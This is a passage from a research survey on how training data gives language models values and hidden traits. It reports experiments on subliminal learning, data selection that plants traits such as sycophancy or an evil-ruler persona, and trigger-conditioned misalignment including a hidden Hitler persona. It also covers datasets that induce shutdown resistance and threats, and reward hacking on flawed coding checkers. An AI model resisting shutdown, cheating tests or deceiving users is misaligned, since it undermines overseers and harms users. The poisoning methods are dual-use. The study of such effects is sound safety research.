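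They repeated the comparison with Olmo 2 7B for refusals of harmful requests. The table gives its scores on HarmBench, a safety test where a higher score means a safer model. The selected examples are those rated most supportive of refusal by influence functions.

| Change to the examples | Selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
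| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal did no more damage than deleting random ones, but rewriting them to comply cut the score by half. Rewriting, like swapping the labels on preference pairs, trains the model toward the opposite behavior. Even random examples had a large effect when rewritten to comply. However, rewriting examples in the safe direction made the model refuse too many harmless requests that merely look dangerous, which lowered its score on a test of such requests from 0.516 to 0.252.

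Rosser and Lee succeeded in filtering out refusal, which seems to conflict with the deletion result, but they deleted at least four times as large a share of the data, and their most effective rankings came from the probe and the AI judge. They failed to reduce bold text, which is harder to reconcile with Luo and colleagues' results because stripping the marks also changed what the examples taught.

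### Predicting a change in values from the average

Some example always ranks highest in an attribution ranking, even when no single example matters much. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) gives the example of a version of Olmo 3 that learned during DPO to affirm a user's psychotic beliefs. The highest-ranked preference pair rewarded compliance and the lowest-ranked one rewarded refusal. The ranking doesn't explain why the pairs favouring compliance outweighed those favouring refusal.

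*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026), a shorter paper on the same research, tries to predict, before training, the combined effect of all the pairs. It measures values with 43,960 questions, each of which forces a choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. An AI judge rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the comparisons into a score for every value. The scores changed most during SFT and DPO. Scores for safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

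For DPO, the prediction uses the same contrast in internal activity as Xiao and Aranguri's probe, but averages it over all the pairs. With v as the direction for a particular value, the predicted change is

s = v · average of [a(x, chosen) − a(x, rejected)]

The method calculates s for every value and ranks the results. The ranking predicts which values should rise relative to others, but not how much each will change. For Olmo 3's DPO stage, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.741 with the actual one, where 1 would be a perfect match.

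Using only 1% of the data gave similar predictions. Sun and colleagues think this suggests that the lessons about values were spread through the dataset. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random sample can estimate an average well even when only some examples carry the signal. If one pair in 20 carried it, a sample of 2,600 pairs would still contain about 130 such pairs. The result is mainly evidence against a handful of pairs having caused the whole change. It doesn't mean that training on 1% of the data would change the model as much as training on all of it.

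If the average determines what a model learns, deleting examples should work best when it shifts that average a lot. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the half of a dataset that opposed its overall effect. SFT on all of WildChat made Olmo safer, and SFT on only the safer half made it safer still. Likewise, DPO on the less safe half of the "helpful" pairs in HH-RLHF reduced safety more than DPO on all of them. Training on only the opposing half of a dataset had smaller, less predictable effects. The average is therefore useful but incomplete, since it doesn't capture how coherent the examples are or how strongly they affect the model.

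Rare examples also contribute little to an average unless they are unusually strong. If 1% of the pairs concern grief, their average difference along v must be 99 times that of the other pairs for them to contribute as much as the other 99%. An example type's share of the data matters more here than it did for backdoors, because the values test covers many ordinary situations, and much of the dataset can affect how the model behaves in them.

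Much of the method's success may come from predicting that a model will refuse less often. In the original test, the answers that most strongly express some values are refusals. For instance, a model can show respect for intellectual property by refusing to copy something. If training makes a model refuse less, its scores on many such values fall together. Sun and colleagues found that the drop in refusals explained most of the change during DPO, and that their method was probably detecting it.

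Sun and colleagues then built a version of the test with questions less likely to prompt refusals and no refusals among its model answers. Changes in values still tended to follow the old refusal pattern, though less closely, which suggests that a broader safety tendency links them. The method sometimes predicted more than refusal alone could explain, and it could also predict whether refusals would rise or fall. They nevertheless call their prediction results "somewhat inconclusive".

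Comparing the chosen answers with the rejected ones can give a wrong prediction because it ignores how the model already answers. In the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF, the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that DPO would make Olmo safer. Olmo became less safe, because even the chosen answers were much less safe than those it would have given on its own.

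## Can a model learn a value that none of its examples show?

Deleting the examples of a trait often fails to remove it from the model, so a model may be able to acquire a trait without seeing any examples of it. A developer who searches the data for such a trait will find nothing to delete. Researchers have produced this effect with lists of numbers, which nobody would use to teach values, and with ordinary preference pairs.

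### Numbers from a model that loves wolves

Cloud and colleagues described the best-known case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait generates data unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the data picks up the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time. They then asked it to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and kept only answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. Next, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction about the animal, and asked this student 50 questions like "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

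When the animal was a wolf and the student had Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the student named a wolf in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The method never worked for dolphins or with Llama 3.1.

The result also depended on the system prompt. The table gives the highest rate the researchers found for each combination of prompts.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Answers naming a wolf |
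|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" (the default) | The same | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 13.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 97.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% |

The student model's preference for wolves mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed, whereas a stable tendency should persist. It was closer to a learned response triggered by a familiar opening than to a value.

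Nief and colleagues trained the students with LoRA, which adds weight matrices whose rank sets how much they can express. With the default prompt, the wolf rate was 1.0% at rank 2, peaked at rank 32 and fell to 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead, so they call it an artifact. A LessWrong post, *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, disputes this. With suitable settings, the effect appeared at every rank in its experiments, but high ranks needed many more distinct number sequences than low ones. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences could not replace new ones, whereas repeating stories about human helpers had strengthened the trait they taught.

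More complex traits can pass through numbers too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model switched to French after a female name, and students trained on its number sequences partly acquired the same rule without seeing any names or French. One version used 90,000 sequences and let the student learn from the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens. Another used 4.5 million sequences and gave the student only the numbers. The students always showed less of the trait than their teachers. Both versions used far more examples than explicit training, where 18 can be enough to make a model hopeless or sycophantic.

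### How numbers can carry a preference

A teacher that loves dogs chooses slightly different numbers from one that doesn't. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested how much of the effect comes from this difference alone. The researchers counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then replaced every number in the training data with a random draw from those frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers, but the students still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, so much of the effect in these models came from how often ordinary numbers appeared. The models had only 160 million parameters, and larger ones may depend more on order.

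A short calculation shows why it would help for the student and teacher to start as the same model. Let θ₀ be the starting weights they share, and let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On a prompt about numbers, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output changes with each weight. A student trained to reduce the squared difference moves its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The dot product of this movement with d shows whether the student is moving towards the teacher:

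dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student partly towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ. This is true whatever the prompt is about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, the difference between their outputs is no longer Jd, so the guarantee no longer holds.

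The calculation covers only one small step with access to the teacher's full output, and moving towards the teacher's weights doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the trait. But Cloud and colleagues' results fit the calculation. *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of Stanford reading-group slides, reports that data from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5.

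In most of these experiments, the teacher's trait came from a system prompt, not from a change in its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for this case. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises it, the system prompt has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and the student learns a vector that points in a similar direction. Such a vector needn't be specific to one trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to state both the teacher's preference and similar ones.

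### Choosing a trait from ordinary preference pairs

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced hidden effects without generating any new data. Their method, logit-linear selection, picks pairs from an existing preference dataset. Take a pair with prompt p, chosen answer A and rejected answer B, and an instruction s such as "You really love owls". The pair's score is

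Δ = [log P(A | p, s) − log P(B | p, s)] − [log P(A | p) − log P(B | p)]

where P is the probability that a scoring model gives to an answer. The score is positive if the instruction would make the model favour the chosen answer more than it otherwise does. A pair about tax returns can have a positive score for owls, just as a teacher that loves dogs can favour certain numbers.

The theory behind the method assumes that the log-probability of an answer is approximately the product of two vectors, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and answer together:

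log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Substituting this into the score gives

Δ ≈ [φ(s) − φ(none)] · [ψ(p, A) − ψ(p, B)]

The first bracket is the direction in which the instruction moves the model. The second is the contrast between the two answers, which DPO trains on. If the selected contrasts all lean slightly in the instruction's direction, training on them should move the model much as the instruction would. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), a lecture by one of the method's inventors, states this as an informal theorem, with the added assumption that the scoring model is similar to the model before training.

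Small leanings can add up quickly. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs whose scores for owls follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of 10,000 random pairs would add up to roughly zero, give or take 100. The top 10,000 would average about 1.75, for a total of about 17,500. The highest score would be around 4.4, less than 0.03% of that total. Removing any one pair would change almost nothing, and a reader who checked the pairs one at a time would see no reason to remove any.

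Aden-Ali and colleagues used Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset for training assistants, and kept the highest-scoring tenth of the pairs. They also removed pairs directly related to the target, such as every pair that mentioned a target animal, and used only English text when the target was a foreign language. Models trained on the remaining pairs still brought up the animal or replied in the language. In an example from Shetty, a model asked about household budgeting warned of "the elephant in the bushes". A third instruction described an evil ruler, and a model trained on the matching pairs recommended punishing dissent harshly when asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as a king.

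Unlike the number sequences, the selected pairs also worked on models from other families. In their lecture notes on the method, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain this by assuming that different models represent prompts and answers in similar ways. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeated the selection, using a scoring model with only 1 billion parameters to pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Every student model in the study became more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the instruction, after DPO on those pairs than after DPO on random pairs. The LessWrong post on LoRA ranks also found that the effect of selected pairs grows with rank, so Nief and colleagues' objection to the number experiments doesn't apply to selected pairs.

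The method failed in one test on Olmo 3's data, where pairs selected for sycophancy worked no better than random ones. The way Olmo's developers made that data may explain why. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work best when the pairs offer a wide range of contrasts. The Olmo pairs all contrasted the same two models, so most of them probably differed in similar ways. A model would then learn nearly the same thing from a random sample as from a selected one.

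### When the examples hint at the trait

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training on outdated bird names gave models a nineteenth-century persona, an effect they called weird generalization. The hidden lesson is easier to understand in this case. A search of the examples for nineteenth-century opinions would have found none, but every example contained a name that pointed to a nineteenth-century writer. On the persona account, the model learns from this evidence of the trait, even though no example shows the trait itself.

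This kind of learning relies on associations the model already has. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created new associations. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character with two traits. One character was interested in quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that showed only the interest in quantum mechanics.

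Models showed no sign of the second trait when trained on only the documents or only the question-and-answer pairs. When trained on both, they showed it in 23% to 93% of test answers, depending on the character and the model. When the fine-tuning instead taught an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence, the wish to conquer humanity appeared in 10% of answers or fewer. The association could also pass through an intermediate trait. When one set of documents linked trait A with trait B and another linked B with C, fine-tuning on A produced C in 64% to 100% of answers, although no document mentioned A and C together.

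The fine-tuning data in this experiment had no examples of the second trait, but the earlier documents had many. A developer therefore can't infer much from a trait's absence in one stage of training without knowing what the model learned in previous stages. Similarly, if a chatty, reassuring style often appears with white lies in the pretraining data, fine-tuning on that style might make a model less honest with a grieving user about the dead cat, even if every fine-tuning example is true. Nobody has tested this link.

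### Thousands of datasets with side effects

By late 2026, researchers had published only about 90 datasets with hidden effects like these, most of them made by hand. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, a study from the AI research organisation Transluce. They produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. Each dataset makes a model trained on it more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drunk driving or acting distressed.

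They generated candidates in four ways. One was an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly made small edits to descriptions of datasets and kept the most successful. Another trained a model to rewrite real post-training answers, and rewarded it when a rewritten answer pushed towards the target behaviour. The other two came from research on subliminal learning, including a version of logit-linear selection for SFT data. The researchers then scored every candidate on three qualities:

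- **Elicitation.** They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the dataset and asked it 75 to 96 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour, and the average had to be above the 95% confidence interval for the original model.
- **Naturalness.** GPT-5.6 Terra compared datasets two at a time and chose the one that looked more like real post-training data. A Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into ratings.
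- **Surprise.** Three versions of GPT-5.6 read the dataset and tried to pick its effect from a list of the eight behaviours. The score was the fraction that failed. In a second version, Claude Opus 4.8 made four guesses without a list.

Only the elicitation score determined which datasets stayed in the collection. The other two scores vary widely, so not all of the 6,575 datasets are both natural and surprising. For 20% of them, all three versions of GPT-5.6 missed the effect. One of these datasets was rated as natural as real data. Its examples are everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on them apologises repeatedly when a user criticises it.

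The effects often carried over to other models. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on every dataset, 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. The share was 84% for datasets whose effects all the GPT-5.6 models had predicted and 53% for datasets whose effects none of them had predicted, so surprising effects carried over less reliably.

The researchers tested whether people could predict the effects by showing 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers, and analysed 168 predictions from the 21 who passed an attention check. These participants chose a correct behaviour 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 86% of the time. Random guessing among the eight options would have scored 50%, because most datasets induced several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct.

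This scoring makes the model look better than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol named the behaviour the dataset was designed to induce in 57% of cases. When it didn't, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study happened to induce. Under this scoring, someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the human researchers. The model was still much better than people at reading the data. When only the intended behaviour counts as correct, its 57% compares with 21% for humans and 12.5% for chance.

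### Forecasting misalignment before training

A developer has a harder problem than the people in that study, who knew that every dataset had an effect and had a list of possible answers. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a forecaster could predict if a dataset would cause a particular failure. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 failures, such as deception and sycophancy, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each. They counted a failure as having emerged if its increase was statistically significant and larger than harmless fine-tuning normally causes. The test used the five strongest models and datasets that the forecaster had not seen.

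Frontier models that simply read a sample of the data did poorly. On a test set where half the failures emerged, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. The researchers did better by breaking the problem into parts. They had an AI agent inspect the dataset and rate how consistently it pushed towards each kind of misbehaviour. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, then combined four numbers:

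- how often that failure had emerged in earlier training runs
- how strongly the data pushed towards that failure
- how strongly the data pushed towards any failure
- how often the model already failed before training

This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. Given one case where a failure emerged and one where it didn't, it assigned the higher probability to the case with the failure 80% of the time. Most of its success came from the third number, the dataset's strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour, which fits the evidence from emergent misalignment.

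The result is weaker evidence about data with no examples of the trait, because most of the 32 datasets contained planted misbehaviour that the agent could find, in some cases mixed into real post-training data at 10% to 50%. The benefit for developers is also uncertain. Removing the examples that the forecaster flagged in UltraChat, a real set of conversations, usually made models choose fewer bad answers on the multiple-choice questions, but in an audit of longer conversations these models did little better than models trained on all the data.

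### How often does this happen by accident?

Researchers engineered almost every dataset described so far. Developers don't normally train assistants on number lists from a model that favors wolves, and logit-linear selection keeps pairs whose effects would mostly cancel out in the full dataset. Ye and colleagues searched through thousands of candidates and kept the ones that worked. They argue that the size of their collection shows that such datasets aren't rare coincidences. Many such datasets do exist, but there are vastly more possible datasets of 150 examples, and we can't estimate what fraction have side effects from a search that selects for them. Many of the effects were also small, and some didn't recur when the researchers trained on the same dataset again.

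Of the 64 datasets in the human study, eight were designed to make a model resist shutdown, but about 43 did so, including roughly 35 of the other 56 that the search produced, which were not designed to have this effect. The researchers think the fine-tuning made a small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, where it had previously given disclaimers. If so, unplanned changes in test scores may be common, but many reflect changes in manner rather than values.

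Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, which didn't show the same misbehaviour in a simulation where the model runs a small retail business. Opus 4.8 also made less money, because scammers fooled it more often and it negotiated worse deals with other agents.

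Anthropic's account doesn't describe the training examples, so some of them may have shown dishonesty. Learning to drive a hard bargain could easily involve some rewarded bluffing, which is a form of dishonesty. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned, but the two models differ in other ways, so we can't tell how much of that improvement came from dropping the business training.

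The case suggests a practical difference from the failed deletions in Olmo 3. Anthropic removed a whole part of the training rather than only the examples that looked most dishonest, so it didn't need to know which examples taught the dishonesty. But this also removed the useful skills those examples taught. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suspects that the removal also made the model easier to attack with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, and argues that a model needs to understand deception without practising it. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without the dishonesty.

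The other well-documented accident is Olmo 3's sycophancy, which came from preference pairs that looked neutral. Deployed models also have smaller unintended faults. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for prompts that make models use a behaviour in the wrong context, such as answering with code when the question doesn't call for it. Tülu 3 made that mistake on 47% of the prompts the search produced for it, Claude Opus 4.5 on 32% and GPT-5.1 on none. Because the search targeted failures, these figures don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

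Nobody has yet measured how often ordinary training data changes a value that none of its examples show. Researchers would need to train a separate model on each of a random sample of real post-training datasets, then test the models for values chosen in advance. For now, the strongest reason to expect such unintended changes is that developers routinely train models on answers written by other models, often from the same family, and subliminal learning works best under those conditions.

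## Does a habit taught in a small part of the data stay there?

Researchers have documented that a habit learned from a few examples can spread to everything the model writes, or appear only when a prompt resembles those examples. A habit that spreads can have an effect far larger than its share of the data. If it appears only on similar prompts, tests that don't include such prompts can miss it.

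### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit in the models behind ChatGPT. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

ChatGPT had an optional personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

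OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. When the company compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, it found that the reward tended to favor the answers with them in 76.2% of the datasets audited, which nobody had intended. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

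The same proportional increase can produce very different absolute increases. Suppose 4% of Nerdy answers and 0.05% of other answers mention a goblin, and training doubles both rates. The rate for Nerdy answers rises by four percentage points, while the rate for other answers rises by 0.05 points, an increase few users would notice. But there are 39 times as many other answers, so they would still account for about a third of all answers that mention a goblin.

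The habit could also spread through the training data, because developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of those answers contain creature words, and the model starts to write such words more often. Some of its answers then go into the SFT data, which makes the model even more likely to use creature words. If one answer in 1,000 mentioned a goblin and each round of this loop doubled the rate, 32 in 1,000 would do so after five rounds, even though no human had written a goblin example. Whether a developer found the habit rare or common would therefore depend on when they counted the examples.

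OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The Nerdy personality was never an option in GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This is consistent with the loop. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the reused answers, so the loop's contribution is unknown. The share of training that used the Nerdy prompt is also unknown, since the 2.5% figure reflects what people chose in ChatGPT.

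Mentioning goblins often is a verbal habit, not a value, so we can't conclude from it that honesty or callousness would spread the same way. The habit was also unusually easy to find, because anyone can search for the word "goblin". A slight increase in flattery could spread through the same loop without anyone noticing.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found the opposite when they mixed the insecure-code examples with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the fine-tuned models eight open questions unrelated to code, once in the standard way and once with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside a Python string.

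| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% added less than three points when the test prompt included the cue and made almost no visible difference when it didn't. The test prompt mattered far more than the share. Thresholds measured with standard questions alone may therefore be too high.

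On some questions, more bad data lowered the rate of misalignment. When a user offered GPT-4o one wish under the coding prompt, misalignment did not rise steadily with the share of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check whether this was chance, and chance does not explain the difference between the highest and lowest rates. They don't explain the pattern in detail. Clarke and colleagues' work on bird names suggests a reason, since ordinary examples helped their models connect a trait to its cue. But the average over all eight questions rose with the share of insecure code, so this can't be the full explanation.

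Code is an easy cue because it looks nothing like ordinary conversation. For a subtler test, the researchers wrote 6,000 recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. After training on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4% of the time when asked about a seafood dinner party with historical figures. All three rates fell to 0% when the questions didn't mention fish or the sea. The misalignment was less contained in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

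A model may also learn a different boundary from the one in the data. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) repeated the recipe experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The model's misalignment rate was 5.4% without a cue and 17.8% with a cue about the sea. With a sentence about cooking in general, the rate was 25.3%, even though 80% of the recipes were safe.

Some cues would be almost impossible to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Only these 90, about 3% of the data, included an instruction to put the answer between special tags. The trained model behaved normally without that instruction, but gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a user included it.

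The researchers tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training to make the odd behaviour seem expected. Their instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never showed the persona when tested without a system prompt, even with the tags. When the researchers restored the instruction, the persona appeared nearly 100% of the time. Some models also adopted it after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

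Later training on good examples worked better, but it didn't remove the misalignment completely. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced its misalignment to nearly zero on standard questions. With the coding prompt, the rate fell to 0.41%, which is low but still about ten times the rate on standard questions.

### Does the model need good examples to learn the boundary?

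In all these mixtures, the good examples lack the cue, so the model can learn when not to misbehave by comparing them with the bad ones. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, removed that contrast by fine-tuning three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters only on bad medical advice. Every prompt included an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags.

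The models gave misaligned answers to between 12.2% and 22.8% of general questions that included the request for tags, but to at most 1.0% of those without it. Adding good medical advice to the data hardly changed this. But all three models had already gone through ordinary post-training, and the good behaviour they learned there may have provided the contrast.

Saxena calls the effect semantic containment because the cue seems to work through its meaning. In one model, rewording the request for tags cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21.8% to 10% or 11%. Another model was fine-tuned on bad advice, with prompts that asked it to begin its answers with "it looks like a duck". It was misaligned in 17.5% of answers with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck", which wasn't in the fine-tuning data.

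Containment was weaker for financial advice. With the tags, 21% to 40% of answers were misaligned, and 6% to 16% still were without them. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and investment are too widespread in general knowledge for a model to keep bad financial advice separate.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, also trained versions of a model on risky financial advice alone, each with a different cue in the system prompt. A random code string barely confined the misalignment, which appeared in 60.7% of answers when the string was present and 49.3% when it was absent. A prompt telling the model it was a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, confined it better, with rates of 67.0% and 27.7%. So a cue that accompanies every bad example doesn't reliably confine what the model learns from them.

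Developers can't rely on a specially designed cue to contain a habit either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a new token meant to confine bad behaviour. On one set of tests, the paper reports a misalignment rate of 21% without any cue, 38% with a "sandbox" cue and 51% with a "quarantine" cue.

### Accidental cues in real training data

The researchers in these experiments chose their cues. *Chunky Post-Training* examines cues that enter real post-training data by accident. Developers assemble this data from many separate datasets, or chunks. If one chunk pairs a distinctive style of prompt with a distinctive kind of answer, the model may learn to give that kind of answer to prompts in that style.

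When a user asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. When a user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle. Both models used a behaviour that would have been appropriate elsewhere. The second mistake is closer to a failure of values, because a grieving user whose question resembles a puzzle might also get analysis instead of care.

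The training data for those models isn't public, so the researchers traced similar faults in Tülu 3, which has public training data. For each fault, they found training answers that showed it and counted the features their prompts shared. The table gives four of the links they found in Tülu 3's 940,000 SFT prompts.

| Cue in the prompt | What Tülu 3 does | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Answers with unnecessary code | One coding dataset with 85% of about 2,000 uses of the word |
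| A question about who made an AI model | Credits its own developer, Ai2, with other companies' models | 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity |
| LaTeX, a notation for mathematics | Invents results from software it can't run | A mathematics dataset making up 6.8% of the data |
| "When did this person invent that?" | Denies true inventions | About 250 corrections of false claims |

The 220 identity prompts, about 0.02% of the data, taught the model a habit that went beyond questions about Tülu 3 but stayed within questions about the makers of AI models. Whether the habit spread depends on how broadly we define the topic of those prompts. They included too few questions about other companies' models for the model to learn when not to apply the habit.

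The researchers tested a suspected cause by varying the number of false-invention examples and retraining. The original examples included questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with answers explaining that he hadn't. A model trained on these would also wrongly deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of the corrections made such mistakes rarer, and so did adding questions about true inventions with correct answers. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

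Unlike most of Rosser and Lee's deletions, this one worked, probably because a recognisable set of examples caused most of the habit, though some of it came from elsewhere. The corrections belong to a collection of about 11,000 examples that teach the model to challenge users, and leaving out the whole collection lowered the general rate of wrong denials.

Later training didn't reliably remove these habits. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, and the researchers found no way to predict which. The 70-billion and 405-billion parameter versions of Tülu 3 had also learned such habits. Extra context helped more than later training did. Claude models failed much less often when tested with Anthropic's published system prompts, though this may be partly because those prompts describe how the model should behave.

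### What might decide between spread and containment

Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They taught two small models four habits, including goblin mentions, sycophancy and cheating on coding tests, under 15 different system prompts each. This produced 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they calculated

narrowness = rate with the training prompt − average rate with other prompts

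A value near zero means a habit has spread, provided it is common with the training prompt. Before fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how much each system prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with no system prompt, averaged over 10,000 web texts. The larger this change, the narrower the habit tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

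A proposed explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" changes this shared persona, so the habit spreads to other prompts. Training with a more unusual prompt, such as one about an amnesiac, mostly changes behaviour under that prompt.

On this account, mentions of goblins should have stayed confined to the Nerdy personality. Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins when prompted with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The rate of mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher with that sentence than with other prompts.

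Training history may explain the difference. In a further test, the researchers first taught the goblin habit without a system prompt, then taught it again under one of three unusual prompts.

| Training | Goblin rate with the unusual prompt | Goblin rate with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With the unusual prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with the unusual one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

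The jump from 0.4% to 68.0% overstates the effect, because the first round of training had already raised the rate with other prompts to 46.4%. The second round still added 22 points, even though the same training had barely affected other prompts when it came first. Sycophancy taught under an unusual prompt also spread more widely after training on goblins, so the two habits didn't need to match. Its narrowness fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

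OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, and some of their reused answers contained goblins, both of which could have helped the habit spread. OpenAI also rewarded the style through reinforcement learning, whereas Zhao and colleagues used SFT for these tests. In a separate test, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a flawed checker, under a prompt describing an expert programmer. The model learned to cheat on about 50% of problems with that prompt, 42% without a system prompt, and 54% with one that explicitly forbade cheating. The habit spread easily to other prompts, but the study didn't teach the same habit under the same prompt with SFT, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning was the reason.

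Zhao and colleagues could also limit the spread by penalising changes to the model's default behaviour:

loss = loss on the habit + KL divergence from the original model without a system prompt

In Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate with the training prompt rose slightly. A version for reinforcement learning reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt reported in the main comparison and mostly preserved the gains in accuracy. With the risky financial advice, however, the penalty confined misalignment more tightly to its cue but left it just as common when the cue was present, so a developer who tested only the default prompt would have missed it.

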